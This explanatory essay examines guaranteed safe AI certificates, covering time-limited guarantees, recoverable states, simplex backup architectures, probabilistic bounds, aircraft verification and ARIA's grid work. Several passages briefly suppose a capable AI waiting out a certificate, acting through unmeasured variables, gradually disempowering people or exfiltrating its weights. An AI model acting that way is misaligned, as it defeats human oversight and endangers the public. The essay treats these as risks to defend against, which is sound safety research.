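The specification determines which effects are relevant, so the requirement to model relevant effects cannot be used to choose between versions. The definition also requires the specification to encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, which is more demanding. Few people would accept a famine just because it began an hour after the guarantee expired. A short guarantee meets this requirement only if society knowingly accepts the cut-off or something else protects people from later effects.

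Many scenarios in which people lose control of AI assume that the AI can reliably carry out complicated plans. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that if the world is predictable enough for such plans, it is also predictable enough for an adequate world model, which could support longer guarantees. This inference is weaker than it looks, because a planner can choose a plan it understands and adjust it along the way, while a verifier has to account for everything that might go wrong. The argument also does not apply to catastrophes that nobody planned.

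### Preventing catastrophe "for all time" or "for a while"

Dalrymple's list included a proposal to specify the absence of catastrophe. Donald Hobson asked whether that absence was supposed to last forever or for a fixed time, such as ten years, and saw problems with both.

Suppose a guarantee should last for all time. The AI system predicts that tiny self-replicating machines will take the whole world apart, record many details of how it used to be, and build computers that use the records in some complicated calculation. Depending on the moral status of the calculation, this might be the end of humanity, or it might be people living on as uploads (minds that run on computers). A specification that bans all such futures could rule out much of what is valuable, while one that permits them could allow terrible ones.

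Even a narrow specification can become ambiguous if it has to hold forever. "The number of living people stays above seven billion" uses only a coarse variable, but its meaning would be unclear in a world with uploaded minds until somebody decided whether they count as living people. Over the next hour or year, everyone can agree on how to count.

If a guarantee only has to rule out catastrophe for a while, people can postpone the question about uploads, but as Hobson observed, "an unfriendly AI can wait too". He suggested that the protective system could block every powerful AI system that human experts had not approved with a cryptographic key, which he thought tricky but perhaps doable. Dalrymple answered that this was what he intended, and pointed to a proposed prize for the holders of such keys.

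The answer is reasonable, but it relies on whoever controls approval to prevent the catastrophe, since a certificate on one system does not stop another system from waiting. Dalrymple's list also relies on effectively global limits on computing power, enforced by monitoring. ARIA now considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely, which makes this the weaker side of the dilemma for supporters of short guarantees. A separate question is whether a certified system could itself hold back harm until its certificate expired.

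### Catastrophes that happen slowly

Some catastrophes might not happen at any identifiable moment. Dalrymple and colleagues include permanent disempowerment, alongside extinction, among the dangers that AI experts have raised. People could lose control gradually, by handing over one decision after another until they no longer had the skill or the authority to take them back. Whether the loss was permanent would depend on everything that happened afterwards, so nobody could establish that within a finite period.

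As a small example, suppose the grid's operators lose 0.01% of their remaining skill each hour because the AI system does their work. If the specification allows a loss of up to 0.1% an hour, the system would meet it every time. After a year, or 8,760 hourly certificates, the operators would have about 42% of the skill they started with.

The problem is how the specification sets its limit, and it can be fixed without a longer period. If the specification required operators to keep at least 90% of their original skill, the verifier would refuse a new certificate after about 44 days. Short certificates can catch slow harm if someone measures the right quantity, compares it with a fixed standard and sets the limit early enough for people to recover. Regular drills could measure grid operators' skill, but nobody has an equally good measure of a society's ability to govern itself.

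Gradual influence on people's beliefs is an especially difficult problem, because the people being influenced also revise the specification between periods. A reader of *A list of core AI safety problems* accepted that a time limit makes a plan less likely to aim at changing people's values, but thought some interference was inevitable. That interference would affect what people asked of the next plan. Another reader doubted that anyone could specify a ban on mass manipulation without first specifying human values or settling what counts as good reasoning.

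Dalrymple replied that the superintelligent system would argue only that a proposed policy meets the specification. People would settle questions of value beforehand, with help from AI systems no smarter than humans. The world model would also contain very little about how people respond to language, which would make manipulation hard to plan. These measures may prevent deliberate persuasion, but people could still become used to a service and adjust their expectations to it without being persuaded.

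### Reading a narrow certificate as a broad one

A restricted guarantee can be correct and still mislead people about how safe they are. An article that Dickson cites is titled *Formal Verification Ensures The Perseverance Rover Lands Safely On Mars*, although the engineers had verified only software. Hatfield-Dodds warns against such over-claiming in a talk. Even a supporter of guaranteed safe AI suggested in a comment on Ammann's post that the name is a misnomer if the method is one imperfect layer of protection among several.

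*Containment Verification* (2026) shows how much a careful guarantee can leave out. Its subtitle promises safety guarantees that do not depend on alignment, meaning whether the AI system has good aims. The method verifies a boundary through which all the system's actions must pass. Its proofs cover the type and details of each action and the state of the surrounding software. They do not cover truthfulness, deception or manipulation, because the boundary discards the meaning of what the AI system writes. They also do not cover timing or hardware faults. The paper states these limits, but a buyer who sees only the word "verified" may not learn of them.

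Collecting many narrow certificates does not necessarily produce a broad one. Franco and Gershenson cite an older result that two systems, each judged secure, can be insecure when connected. They also cite an experiment in which combinations of language models produced vulnerable code in 43% of trials, compared with 3% for models working alone. Nobody had formally certified those models, but the problem is the same because each check covered a component and the harm came from the combination. A certified grid controller and a certified electricity-trading system could interact in a way that neither world model includes.

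Misreading a certificate can also cause harm. A grid company that takes an hourly guarantee about frequency as proof that its AI system is safe may cut back on manual drills and inspections, which protected against lost skills and worn transformers. The guarantee never covered those risks, so the company could end up less safe than it was without the certificate, even though every proof was valid. A certificate should therefore state its period, variables and assumptions as prominently as its probability, and regulators should not accept it as a reason to drop safeguards against risks it does not cover.

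Instead of making the certificate cover a longer period, some researchers would have the verifier show that a trusted backup can still bring the system to safety. These researchers, Dalrymple and the critics disagree about how many of the feared catastrophes a short, narrow guarantee would exclude, and about whether long-run effects are dangerous simply because nobody can predict them. They also disagree about whether a capable system could cause harm after the period ends, or through something nobody measured, while every certificate remained valid, and whether a verifier can establish that people will be able to recover from a harm they did not foresee.

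## The view that certificates should guarantee a way back to safety

A certificate for a short period can protect people for much longer if the verifier shows both that the system stays within its limits until the certificate expires and that it ends in a recoverable state, from which a trusted backup controller can still bring it to safety. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* uses this idea to answer the complaint that guarantees would be too short to be useful. Control engineers developed the mathematics for industrial plants and vehicles long before anyone proposed the idea for advanced AI.

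### How a short check can pass too late

Suppose a car is travelling towards a wall at 30 metres per second, or 108 km/h. It can brake at 6 metres per second squared, so it needs 30² / (2 × 6) = 75 metres to stop. A verifier approves any action that causes no collision within two seconds. When the wall is 61 metres away, the verifier approves driving on at the same speed, because the car will cover only 60 metres in two seconds. But even if the car braked at once, it would hit the wall at about 47 km/h.

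Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* that a system can satisfy all its constraints now and still be in a state from which no action can prevent a later violation.

A longer check would catch this mistake. A three-second check would reject driving on as soon as the wall was within 90 metres, which leaves enough room to brake. On a wet road that halved the braking, though, the car would need 150 metres to stop, so the check would have to cover at least five seconds. Choosing a safe length therefore requires working out when the car can still stop, and the check can test that condition directly. With v for the speed and d for the distance to the wall, the car can stop in time on a dry road when d ≥ v²/12. If the verifier runs every tenth of a second, in which the car covers 3 metres, it should approve driving on at full speed only when the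 wall is at least 78 metres away. This check covers only a tenth of a second, but it always leaves the car enough room to stop.

In the formula for a restricted guarantee, this adds one condition on the final state:

for every model m in M:  Pₘ( h(xₜ) ∈ S for every t = 0, 1, …, T, and x_T ∈ R ) ≥ 1 − δ

R is the set of recoverable states, from which the backup controller can keep the observables in the safe region S from then on, whichever model in M is right. R has to be defined in terms of the full state x, because the observables that h keeps may not be enough to determine whether the backup would work.

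For example, suppose a grid's backup power stations take 30 minutes to start and would have to replace 200 megawatts. An ordinary one-hour certificate covering only frequency and line loads would let the AI system empty the batteries by the end of the hour. A certificate that also required recoverability would make the system keep at least 100 megawatt-hours in the batteries, enough to cover the 30 minutes until the power stations are running.

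### Ending every plan in a safe place

Many industrial controllers use model predictive control. The controller plans a limited time ahead, carries out the first part of the plan, measures the result and plans again. Each plan can look good while the sequence of plans leads to a bad outcome, as with the car.

Chen and Allgöwer (1998), in *A Quasi-Infinite Horizon Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Scheme with Guaranteed Stability*, required every plan to end in a terminal region around the desired state. This region is invariant under a simple controller, so the controller can keep the system there indefinitely. When the purpose is safety, engineers call such a region a terminal safe set.

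Suppose there is a ten-step plan that breaks no constraint and ends in the terminal safe set. After the controller carries out the first step, the other nine still lead to the terminal safe set, and the simple controller can add a tenth without leaving it. So there is a valid ten-step plan at the next moment too, and by the same reasoning at every later moment, although no plan looks more than ten steps ahead. This property is called recursive feasibility. Chen and Allgöwer point out that their guarantee depends on finding a valid plan each time, not the best one.

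They tested the method on a simulated unstable system with two variables. Without a terminal region, a controller that planned 1.5 time units ahead failed to stabilise the system, and they found by trial and error that it had to plan 3.5 units ahead. With the terminal region, 1.5 units were enough, and computing time fell by 44% to 63%. They also tried a stricter rule that every plan must end exactly at the desired state. Under that rule, the controller had no valid plan from four of the six starting points, even when it planned 3.5 units ahead.

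A larger terminal set therefore allows shorter plans. If the plan must end with the car at a standstill, a plan that starts at 30 metres per second has to cover five seconds of braking. If it can end in any state with enough braking distance, it only has to cover a tenth of a second. However, someone has to establish beforehand that the car can stop from all of those states.

Chen and Allgöwer's proof assumes perfect measurements and no disturbances. Later work relaxes this:

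- *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) lets a learned controller act only if a path to the terminal safe set remains, and otherwise follows the last path it found. Because the real system may stray from the plan, the filter tightens the constraints to leave a margin, and the guarantee holds with a chosen probability.
- *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (2018) proves for linear systems with disturbances that the states with a valid plan themselves form an invariant.
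- *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021) adds a way to return to the permitted region after an unexpected disturbance has already pushed the system out of it.

Calculating the whole set of recoverable states is much harder than checking one plan. Schoellig and colleagues note that methods for finding the largest such set need computation that grows exponentially with the number of variables. Searching for a backup plan from the current state avoids this, but requires solving a planning problem at every step. For a system as large as a national grid, only searching for a backup plan looks practical.

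### The black-box simplex architecture

In a simplex architecture, a powerful but unverified controller runs the system, and a monitor switches to a simpler backup controller when danger approaches. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which stops fighter aircraft from flying into the ground. Its backup is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up. Some engineers would verify the backup thoroughly in advance, but others make no assumptions about it and check its plans as the system runs.

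Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, take the second approach. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment.) Their design stores a sequence of commands that is known to be safe, and repeats five steps:

1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The backup controller works out a sequence that begins with this command and then leads to safety.
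3. A decision module checks the sequence in a model of the system. If the sequence is permanently safe, it replaces the stored one. If it isn't, or if the check takes too long, the module keeps the stored one.
4. The module carries out the first command of the stored sequence and removes it. If only one command is left, the module keeps repeating it.
5. The system moves to a new state.

The safety proof is by induction. The store starts with a permanently safe sequence. At each step, the module either continues with that sequence, whose remaining commands are still safe, or replaces it with another safe one, so the store always contains a way to safety. The proof makes no assumption about either controller, so in the model the system stays safe even if the advanced controller issues commands meant to cause a crash.

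A module that rejected every new sequence would also be safe, but it would make the advanced controller useless. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, which shows that the advanced controller keeps full control if it only proposes commands from which recovery is possible, and if the backup and the decision module always identify a safe sequence when one exists.

Simulations tested the design with F-16 aircraft flying towards each other across a circle. The backup used neural networks from a collision-avoidance system designed for two aircraft. With three aircraft, that system alone let two of them pass within 175 feet of each other, inside the 500 feet that counts as a near mid-air collision. With the black-box design and a required separation of 1,500 feet, the closest distance was 1,602 feet. With 15 aircraft, the original system caused a collision, while the black-box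 design kept them at least 1,500.5 feet apart. In another test, 12 robots crossed a circle without colliding, and the decision module rejected the proposed commands ten times.

These results show that engineers can combine two unreliable controllers into a system that is safe in the model. They are weaker evidence about real aircraft, because the decision module checked the F-16 plans in a simulation without gusts or sensor errors. To allow for such disturbances, the module would have to calculate every state the system might reach. Mehmood and colleagues did this for seven robots in about two milliseconds, but considered it intractable for large nonlinear systems.

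Ammann argues that, with this architecture, the verifier only has to look a short time ahead, "over at least two time steps", to confirm that the backup could still take over. This is true of the advanced controller's commands, but the backup's stored sequence must be safe permanently. That long-run guarantee is easier to establish because the backup's behaviour can be much simpler. For example, it is easier to show that a parked car will stay parked than to predict everything a driving AI system might do over the next year.

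Even simple long-run claims depend on the model. The aircraft simulation begins with a stored plan to fly in circles forever. The model includes each aircraft's position, speed and engine thrust but not its fuel, so the plan is permanently safe in the model, whereas a real aircraft would have to land.

### Certificates that bound a probability

Some disturbances are random and have no fixed maximum size, so a verifier can at best bound the risk. The danger scores described earlier can provide such a bound. Let V(x) ≥ 0 be the score of state x, and let λ be the threshold that every unsafe state reaches. Suppose that, from any state where the score is below λ, the expected score at the next step is no higher than the present one. Mathematicians call such a sequence of scores a supermartingale. The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most

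V(x₀) / λ,

where x₀ is the starting state.

To see why, suppose we freeze the score as soon as it reaches λ. The frozen score still never rises in expectation, so its average after T steps is at most V(x₀). Let p be the probability that the score has reached λ by then. Those cases contribute at least λp to the average, and the others contribute at least zero. So λp is at most V(x₀), and p is at most V(x₀)/λ. This bound does not depend on T, so it holds for all time. If the score starts at 0.01 and the threshold is 1, the risk of ever reaching the threshold is at most 1%.

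If the expected score can rise by up to c at each step, the same argument gives (V(x₀) + cT) / λ, the bound that weakens with time. If c is 0.0001, the bound is 2% for 100 steps, 11% for 1,000 and more than 100% for 10,000.

A simple model of a grid produces exactly these numbers. The frequency starts 0.05 hertz from its standard value. Each minute the controller removes a tenth of the deviation, while changes in demand add a random shock with mean zero and standard deviation 0.005 hertz. The score is four times the squared deviation, so it starts at 0.01 and reaches 1 when the frequency is half a hertz off. The expected score after a minute is 0.81 times the present score plus 0.0001, so the expected rise is never more than 0.0001. After about a week, the certificate no longer guarantees anything.

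The grid in this model is not in danger after a week, since its frequency typically varies by only about 0.01 hertz once the initial deviation has died away. A different score, which grows exponentially with the squared deviation, gives a bound far below one in a trillion even for a century, provided the shocks follow a normal distribution. A better score can tighten the bound, but it can't correct the model, and the assumption of normally distributed shocks is doubtful. A normal distribution makes very large shocks almost impossible, while a real grid can lose a power station without warning.

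The model also shows why a guarantee for all time is often impossible. Its shocks are normally distributed and so have no maximum size, which means that one large enough to push the frequency out of its range will eventually arrive, even if it takes longer than the age of the universe. Any score that starts below the threshold must therefore rise in expectation from some state. If the shocks have a maximum size, the controller may be able to keep the frequency within an invariant, as in the systems that Wu and colleagues study, and the guarantee can then last forever.

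Control theorists have used certificates of this kind for years. *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2025) cites *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* (2007), and *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (2026) cites Steinhardt and Tedrake's *Finite-Time Regional Verification of Stochastic Non-Linear Systems* (2012). The mathematics is easy to get wrong. *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* also cites a 2023 paper by So, Clark and Fan titled *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold*.

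People can rarely write down a good score for a complicated system, so researchers train neural networks to find one. In his revised thesis for ARIA, Ammann favours these neural certificates because checking one takes far less work than finding it. Checking is still difficult because the condition on the expected score must hold in every state, and training tests it only in a sample. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) describes enforcing the conditions everywhere as an open challenge. Earlier methods for systems that change in discrete steps check every state by dividing the states into cells, which has mostly limited these methods to systems with few variables.

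The same mathematics gives a probabilistic version of the simplex argument. Let V(x) be the probability that the backup controller would eventually fail if it took over in state x. The verifier allows the AI system's action only if it does not raise V in expectation. The backup's own next action always passes this test, so an allowed action is always available. The total risk then never exceeds the backup's risk at the start, however long the AI system runs. If the verifier allows V to rise by up to c at each step, the risk can grow with time, as it does when operators keep renewing ordinary certificates. In both cases, the bound can't be better than the backup, so a backup that would fail 1% of the time supports only a 99% guarantee.

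### Backups for an economy or a society

Mehmood and colleagues suggest that a car could pull over, a drone could land, and a group of aircraft could circle until people intervene. An economy has no obvious equivalent. Stock exchanges pause trading after steep falls, and a pause of a few hours does little harm. But if banks stopped all payments for a month, many people could not buy food.

The most plausible backup for an economic task is whatever arrangement handled it before the AI system. Suppose an AI system schedules food deliveries to a country's supermarkets, which hold three days' stock. If human planners would need five days to take over, the food supply is not recoverable, even when every shelf is full. A certificate could require the shops to hold more than five days' stock, or require regular drills showing that the planners can take over within two days. Both conditions are measurable,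 so recoverability is a realistic aim for particular services. It is expensive, though, because companies often adopt automation to hold less stock and employ fewer planners.

A safe state is much harder to define for a whole economy. People disagree about how much unemployment or inequality is acceptable, and economists disagree about how an economy would respond to emergency measures. ARIA's programme does not claim to have solved this. The revised thesis places macroeconomics among the fields where the programme aims for better scientific models, not certified autonomous control.

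"Recoverable" is also ambiguous when people apply it to a society. In the simplex architecture, the backup must prevent the system from ever leaving the permitted region. *Predictive control barrier functions* deals with a weaker kind of recovery, in which the controller brings the system back after it has left the region. A brief violation of a power grid's frequency limits may do little harm. But a country that rebuilds its institutions after a famine has recovered only in the weaker sense, because the deaths can't be reversed. A guarantee against catastrophe therefore has to ensure that the system never leaves the permitted region.

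Ammann considers recoverability easier to verify than safety in general. Recoverability also has an advantage when people have not foreseen every danger. Food stocks help in a shortage whatever caused it, and practised planners can respond to problems that no modeller listed. This is a good reason to preserve such capacities, but a verifier can prove them sufficient only against the dangers in its model. It also has to measure the backup's condition against a fixed standard, as it would the skill of a grid's operators.

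### When switching to the backup does harm

If turning an AI system off would cause harm, the backup should take over its work. In the 2024 thesis, Dalrymple proposed training a separate backup policy that performs worse at the task but has stronger safety guarantees in a wider range of situations. For a power grid, this could be a cautious controller that keeps more power stations running than the grid needs. Burning the extra fuel would be acceptable for a few hours.

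Switching to a backup can itself be dangerous. Suppose that handing a grid over to manual control causes a blackout once in a thousand times. If the monitor raises one false alarm a day, the handovers would cause a blackout about every three years. Hourly certificates with δ at one in a million would allow a violation only about every 114 years, so the guarantee for the main controller would be a poor guide to the safety of the whole grid. Ammann's revised thesis addresses this risk by proposing to certify the main controller, the monitor and the backup together.

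The specification also has to say what harm is measured against. One of Dalrymple's examples limits the probability that an AI controller harms someone who would have been unharmed if the controller had done nothing. This works well while people can manage without the AI system. Once a hospital depends on it, doing nothing could injure many patients, and harm to those patients would no longer count. The standard would therefore become more lenient as people came to rely on the system. A fixed comparison, such as the injury rate before the hospital adopted the system, would avoid this.

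The induction behind the simplex architecture also needs a safe plan to start from. If people already depend on an AI system and have no working backup, there is no safe plan to store, and a verifier will not create one, even if it checks every later step correctly. Requiring a backup is therefore much easier before deployment, while the old equipment still works and the people who know how to run it are still employed.

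## What restricted guarantees still rule out

Even with a working backup, a restricted guarantee rules out only some of the harms an AI system could cause, so its value depends on how much of the total danger those harms make up. Verified aircraft software and learned controllers give some evidence of what such guarantees achieve in practice, but there is much less evidence about how much catastrophic risk they would rule out.

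### Four kinds of harm

A harm is fast if it happens during the certified period and slow if it happens later, so a blackout tomorrow is slow under a one-hour certificate but fast under a one-week one. A harm is modelled if it appears in a variable that the specification limits, rather than one it omits. The table gives an example of each combination for a grid whose specification limits frequency and line loads for one hour.

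| | Modelled variable | Omitted variable |
|---|---|---|
| Within the hour | The frequency falls too low, and protective equipment disconnects a city. | A hydroelectric station raises its output sharply to support the frequency, and the released water drowns people downstream. |
| After the hour | The AI system empties the batteries in the afternoon, and the frequency collapses in the evening. | Operators lose the skills they would need to run the grid by hand. |

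A valid certificate limits only fast, modelled harm. Two grids can have identical frequency and line loads for the whole hour, even if on one of them released water drowns people after 30 minutes and the frequency collapses after 90. The formula for a restricted guarantee depends only on the observables up to step T, so it gives both grids the same probability, and any bound that holds for one also holds for the other.

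The benefit of certification therefore depends on how the original risk is divided. Suppose an uncertified system has a total risk r, and a share s of that risk comes from fast, modelled harm. If certification changes nothing else, the remaining risk is at most

(1 − s)r + δ.

With r at 1% and δ at one in a million, certification cuts the risk to about 0.1% if s is 90%, but only to about 0.9% if s is 10%.

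Designers can extend a guarantee to more harms. If the specification limits how quickly a hydroelectric station may raise its output, the model covers the flood. If it requires the hour to end in a recoverable state, the AI system can't leave the batteries too low for the evening. But somebody has to think of each addition, and each one makes the model larger.

A verifier can cover combinations of events that are too numerous to test, provided its model allows for them. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* gives the example of a transformer that overheats in an unexpected heatwave just as cloud cover reduces renewable output. Testers may have tried each event without trying them together. A grid with 1,000 components has about 166 million combinations of three simultaneous failures, and simulating each for one second would take more than five years. A verifier can sometimes cover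 all of them with one argument. *Subversion resistance for free from formal verification* applies the same reasoning to unanticipated attacks on software.

### Proofs about aircraft

ACAS X is a family of systems that advise pilots and drones how to avoid nearby aircraft. Jeannin, Ghorbal, Kouskoulas and colleagues (2015), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, modelled an encounter between two aircraft in which the pilot is advised to climb or descend and complies after a short delay. They proved under what conditions the advice keeps the aircraft from coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They then checked a development version of ACAS X and found cases where its advice conflicted with these conditions. The proof did not cover a third aircraft or a pilot who ignores the advice.

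The version for drones, ACAS Xu, shows how much can depend on the choice of property. Its designers stored the advice in a large table, and researchers compressed an early prototype's table of about two gigabytes into 45 neural networks that take up about three megabytes. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett, Dill and colleagues (2017) proved several properties of these networks, each concerning a single decision. For example, they proved for most of the networks that if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within certain ranges of distance and speed, the network will not advise that the drone is clear of conflict.

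In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) examined whole encounters instead. They divided the possible situations into cells and worked backwards from collisions to find which starting situations could lead to them. They assumed, in the drone's favour, that it had perfect sensors and followed all advice instantly, and that the other aircraft flew in a straight line. They still found encounters in which the networks steered the drone into a collision.

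Proofs about single decisions did not prove that the drone would avoid collisions. The certified period must be at least as long as the harm takes to develop, which may be a minute or two for two aircraft. The attempt to prove safety over a longer period failed, but it gave engineers specific encounters to study.

Verified software has also withstood deliberate attack. In the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme, run by the US military's research agency DARPA, researchers used proofs to secure a quadcopter's flight software. Expert teams then tried to break into it and failed, according to Defense One (2025). According to Ammann's revised thesis, verified components, including the operating-system core seL4, also held up under sustained attack on real systems, one of them a helicopter with people on board.

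These tests are better evidence than a simulation, because the attackers were free to look for errors in the proof's assumptions. They support the claim in the National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) that formal methods are the gold standard for high assurance. But *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* points out that a software proof shows only that the program matches its specification. Secure flight software, for example, does not stop a gust of wind from blowing a quadcopter into a tree. Defense One therefore goes too far in claiming that a proof guarantees the intended behaviour in all conditions, even unimagined ones.

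### Bounds for a learned controller

The networks in ACAS Xu imitate a table that engineers had already computed. Other neural network controllers use reinforcement learning to find out by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker (2020) developed an early method for bounding the risk that such a controller fails within a fixed number of steps.

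They trained controllers for two standard benchmarks. One keeps a pendulum upright, and the other moves a cart so that the pole on top of it does not fall. To represent faulty hardware, each action had a 20% chance of happening twice. The method then works as follows:

1. It groups the possible starting states into boxes, each of which gives a range for every variable.
2. It splits each box until the network chooses the same action everywhere within each part.
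3. It calculates a new box that contains every state each part could move to, once for the normal action and once for the repeated one. A box that touches a failure state counts as a failure.
4. It repeats this for the required number of steps and finds the highest probability of failure over all the parts.

Every step keeps everything that could happen in the detailed model, so Bacci and Parker could prove that the result is never lower than the true probability of failure in that model. This is a sound abstraction, with boxes as its simplified states. To tighten the bounds, the method splits the boxes that still look unsafe and repeats the calculation. After 50 rounds for the pendulum, it had found safe starting regions that had not looked safe at first.

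The guarantees covered seven steps, which at the benchmarks' usual settings is about a third of a second for the pendulum and a seventh of a second for the cart. The pendulum has two state variables. Its abstraction grew to about 225,000 boxes, and the calculation took roughly 50 minutes. The cart has four state variables. Its abstraction needed up to 75,000 boxes, and the calculation took roughly 30 minutes.

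Most of this work comes from covering all the starting states at once. From one exact starting state, the repeated actions allow at most 2⁷ = 128 courses of events over seven steps, which a computer can check immediately. But instruments never measure a state exactly, so a practical guarantee has to cover at least a small box of states.

Bacci and Parker also assumed that they knew the physics exactly. The guarantee did not cover wind, a worn motor or anything from the eighth step on. The result is weak evidence about real machines, but it mattered because it showed that someone could compute a sound bound for a learned controller at all.

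Later research has relaxed some of these limits. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) checks a learned danger score while the system runs, and only for states the system could soon reach. This avoids examining every possible state in advance and requires no access to the controller. The approach resembles the renewable certificates that Dalrymple proposed. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, verify controllers that have only an uncertain estimate of their own state. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability finds the states from which the worst possible disturbances could force a failure.

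Size remains a problem. None of the systems that Nazeri and colleagues tested in 2026 had more state variables than the cart in 2020.

### Why a loose bound leads to a refusal

Calculating with ranges can make a bound much looser than it needs to be. Suppose the grid's frequency may be up to 0.1 hertz above or below its standard value, and the controller removes half of this deviation every minute. If d is the deviation, the next deviation is

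d − 0.5d.

The real deviation shrinks by half, to at most 0.05 hertz. Simple interval arithmetic gives a range that is half again as wide as before, because it treats the two terms as if they could vary separately. The first lies between −0.1 and 0.1 and the second between −0.05 and 0.05, so the calculated difference lies between −0.15 and 0.15.

The error builds up with each step. The calculated range is about 0.34 hertz either way after three minutes and 0.51 after four, which exceeds the permitted 0.5 hertz. The verifier can therefore certify this grid for three minutes but not four, even though the real frequency is moving steadily towards its standard value.

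There are two ways to tighten the calculation. One is to rewrite the formula as 0.5d, which removes the problem here. More advanced methods do something similar by tracking how quantities depend on each other, and *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) teaches control engineers to use one such tool for neural networks. The other way is to split the range into pieces. With 20 equal pieces, the calculated range after one minute is 0.055 hertz either way, close to the true 0.05. But when there are many variables to split, the number of boxes soon becomes unmanageable.

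A loose bound is inconvenient but not dangerous in itself, because it can make the verifier refuse a harmless action but can't make it approve a harmful one. Let p be the true probability of a violation in the model and b the calculated bound. Soundness means that p ≤ b, and the verifier approves an action only if b ≤ δ, so every approved action has p ≤ δ, however loose the bound is. For example, if δ is below 30%, the verifier refuses an action with b = 30% even if p is zero.

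An unsound bound fails in the opposite direction. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes a delivery robot that has learned its way around a warehouse mostly from the main corridor. Its world model predicts that a shortcut is safe, but the robot has never encountered the forklifts that use that route. It may hit one unless the verifier treats the unfamiliar route as uncertified. Delgrange notes that current estimates of how far a model differs from reality tend to be cautious, but often assume that the robot has already explored everywhere.

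On a grid, refusals are safe only if the backup works. A bound that is too loose can also cause accidents indirectly, by leading to frequent refusals that tempt operators to raise δ or override the verifier.

### What the Safeguarded AI programme has produced for the grid

Power grids were meant to be one of the first large tests of these methods. ARIA has put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, according to its *Funded projects*. Its grid project at Oxford aimed to fill a gap that industry recognised. Thomas Morstyn, who leads the project, told the University of Oxford (2025) that the lack of rigorous safeguards was the main obstacle to power companies adopting AI.

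PSAL Oxford lists two main results from 2026. One is a learning method that coordinates large numbers of devices, such as electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries, while accounting for the network's limits. The other uses reinforcement learning to adjust how much power an AI data centre's processors may draw, so that the data centre can help steady the grid's frequency. Both concern control, but the list includes no certified controller. Accounting for a limit during training makes violations rarer but doesn't prove a bound on them.

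*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) explains that methods with theoretical guarantees are hard to apply to power grids because many grid actions are discrete and come in combinations. Forty switches, each either open or closed, have about a trillion joint settings. Ranges help little because a switch has no positions between open and closed. Ammann also accepts in the revised thesis that an explicit proof that a neural network keeps a grid stable may be out of reach. The grid examples therefore remain illustrations of what a certificate could do.

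The programme's work on software has a more manageable target. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, an ARIA-funded project to build verified software for running large language models. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and each prediction is a well-defined mathematical function of the model's weights and the preceding tokens, so the project has an unusually clear specification. Software that meets this specification would rule out programming errors and some forms of tampering, but if the model's answer is harmful, the software would still compute it correctly.

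Narrow guarantees like this one are easier to judge than broad claims of safety. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) argues that a proof's limits make it meaningful, because anyone can inspect the property, model and assumptions behind it. For Keystone, an inspector can see that the guarantee does not cover the content of the answers.

### How much catastrophic risk is fast and measurable

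Many disasters develop slowly but depend on an earlier step that happens quickly and is easy to measure. If every route to the disaster passes through that step, a certificate covering a short period can prevent a harm that would have come long after the certificate expired. Its value therefore depends on how early a measurable step occurs and whether anyone can bypass it.

An order for the DNA of a dangerous virus has such a step. An epidemic might take months to develop, but a synthesis company receives the order as a sequence of letters and can check it in minutes. Omohundro's proposal would apply at this point, by proving that a machine can make only sequences on an approved list. Most companies instead compare orders with sequences known to be dangerous, and AI can make that comparison less reliable. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design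 tools*, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) used protein-design software to create altered versions of dangerous proteins. Existing screening tools could not reliably detect them, though updated tools did considerably better.

The observable in that case was similarity to a known threat, which is only a proxy for danger. An approved list avoids this weakness but would block much legitimate research. Neither method stops someone from ordering from a company that doesn't screen, or from using their own machine. A certificate for one company's equipment could therefore be valid and still prevent few attacks.

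An attack on a power grid fits a short certificate better, because the damage appears within minutes in quantities that operators already measure. In December 2015, attackers took control of computers at three Ukrainian electricity distributors, opened circuit breakers and cut off about 225,000 customers. They used stolen passwords and gave commands that the software was designed to accept, so a proof that the software worked correctly would not have stopped them. A verifier that predicted the effect of each command could have prevented them from disconnecting so many customers at once, provided they could not bypass it.

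Workers restored the supply within hours by operating equipment by hand. A blackout that short is rarely a catastrophe, but one that lasted for weeks across a large country could be. The risk of catastrophe therefore depends on repairs, spare transformers and practised staff, which a certificate for frequency alone does not cover.

Theft of an AI model's weights would be another fast, measurable event. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes verified network equipment that limits how much data an AI agent can send out. The limit would work even if nobody knew why the agent was sending the data, but it has to cover the total sent over the system's life. If the weights take up one terabyte, an agent limited to one gigabyte an hour could send all of them out in about six weeks. A lifetime limit of 100 gigabytes would prevent this.

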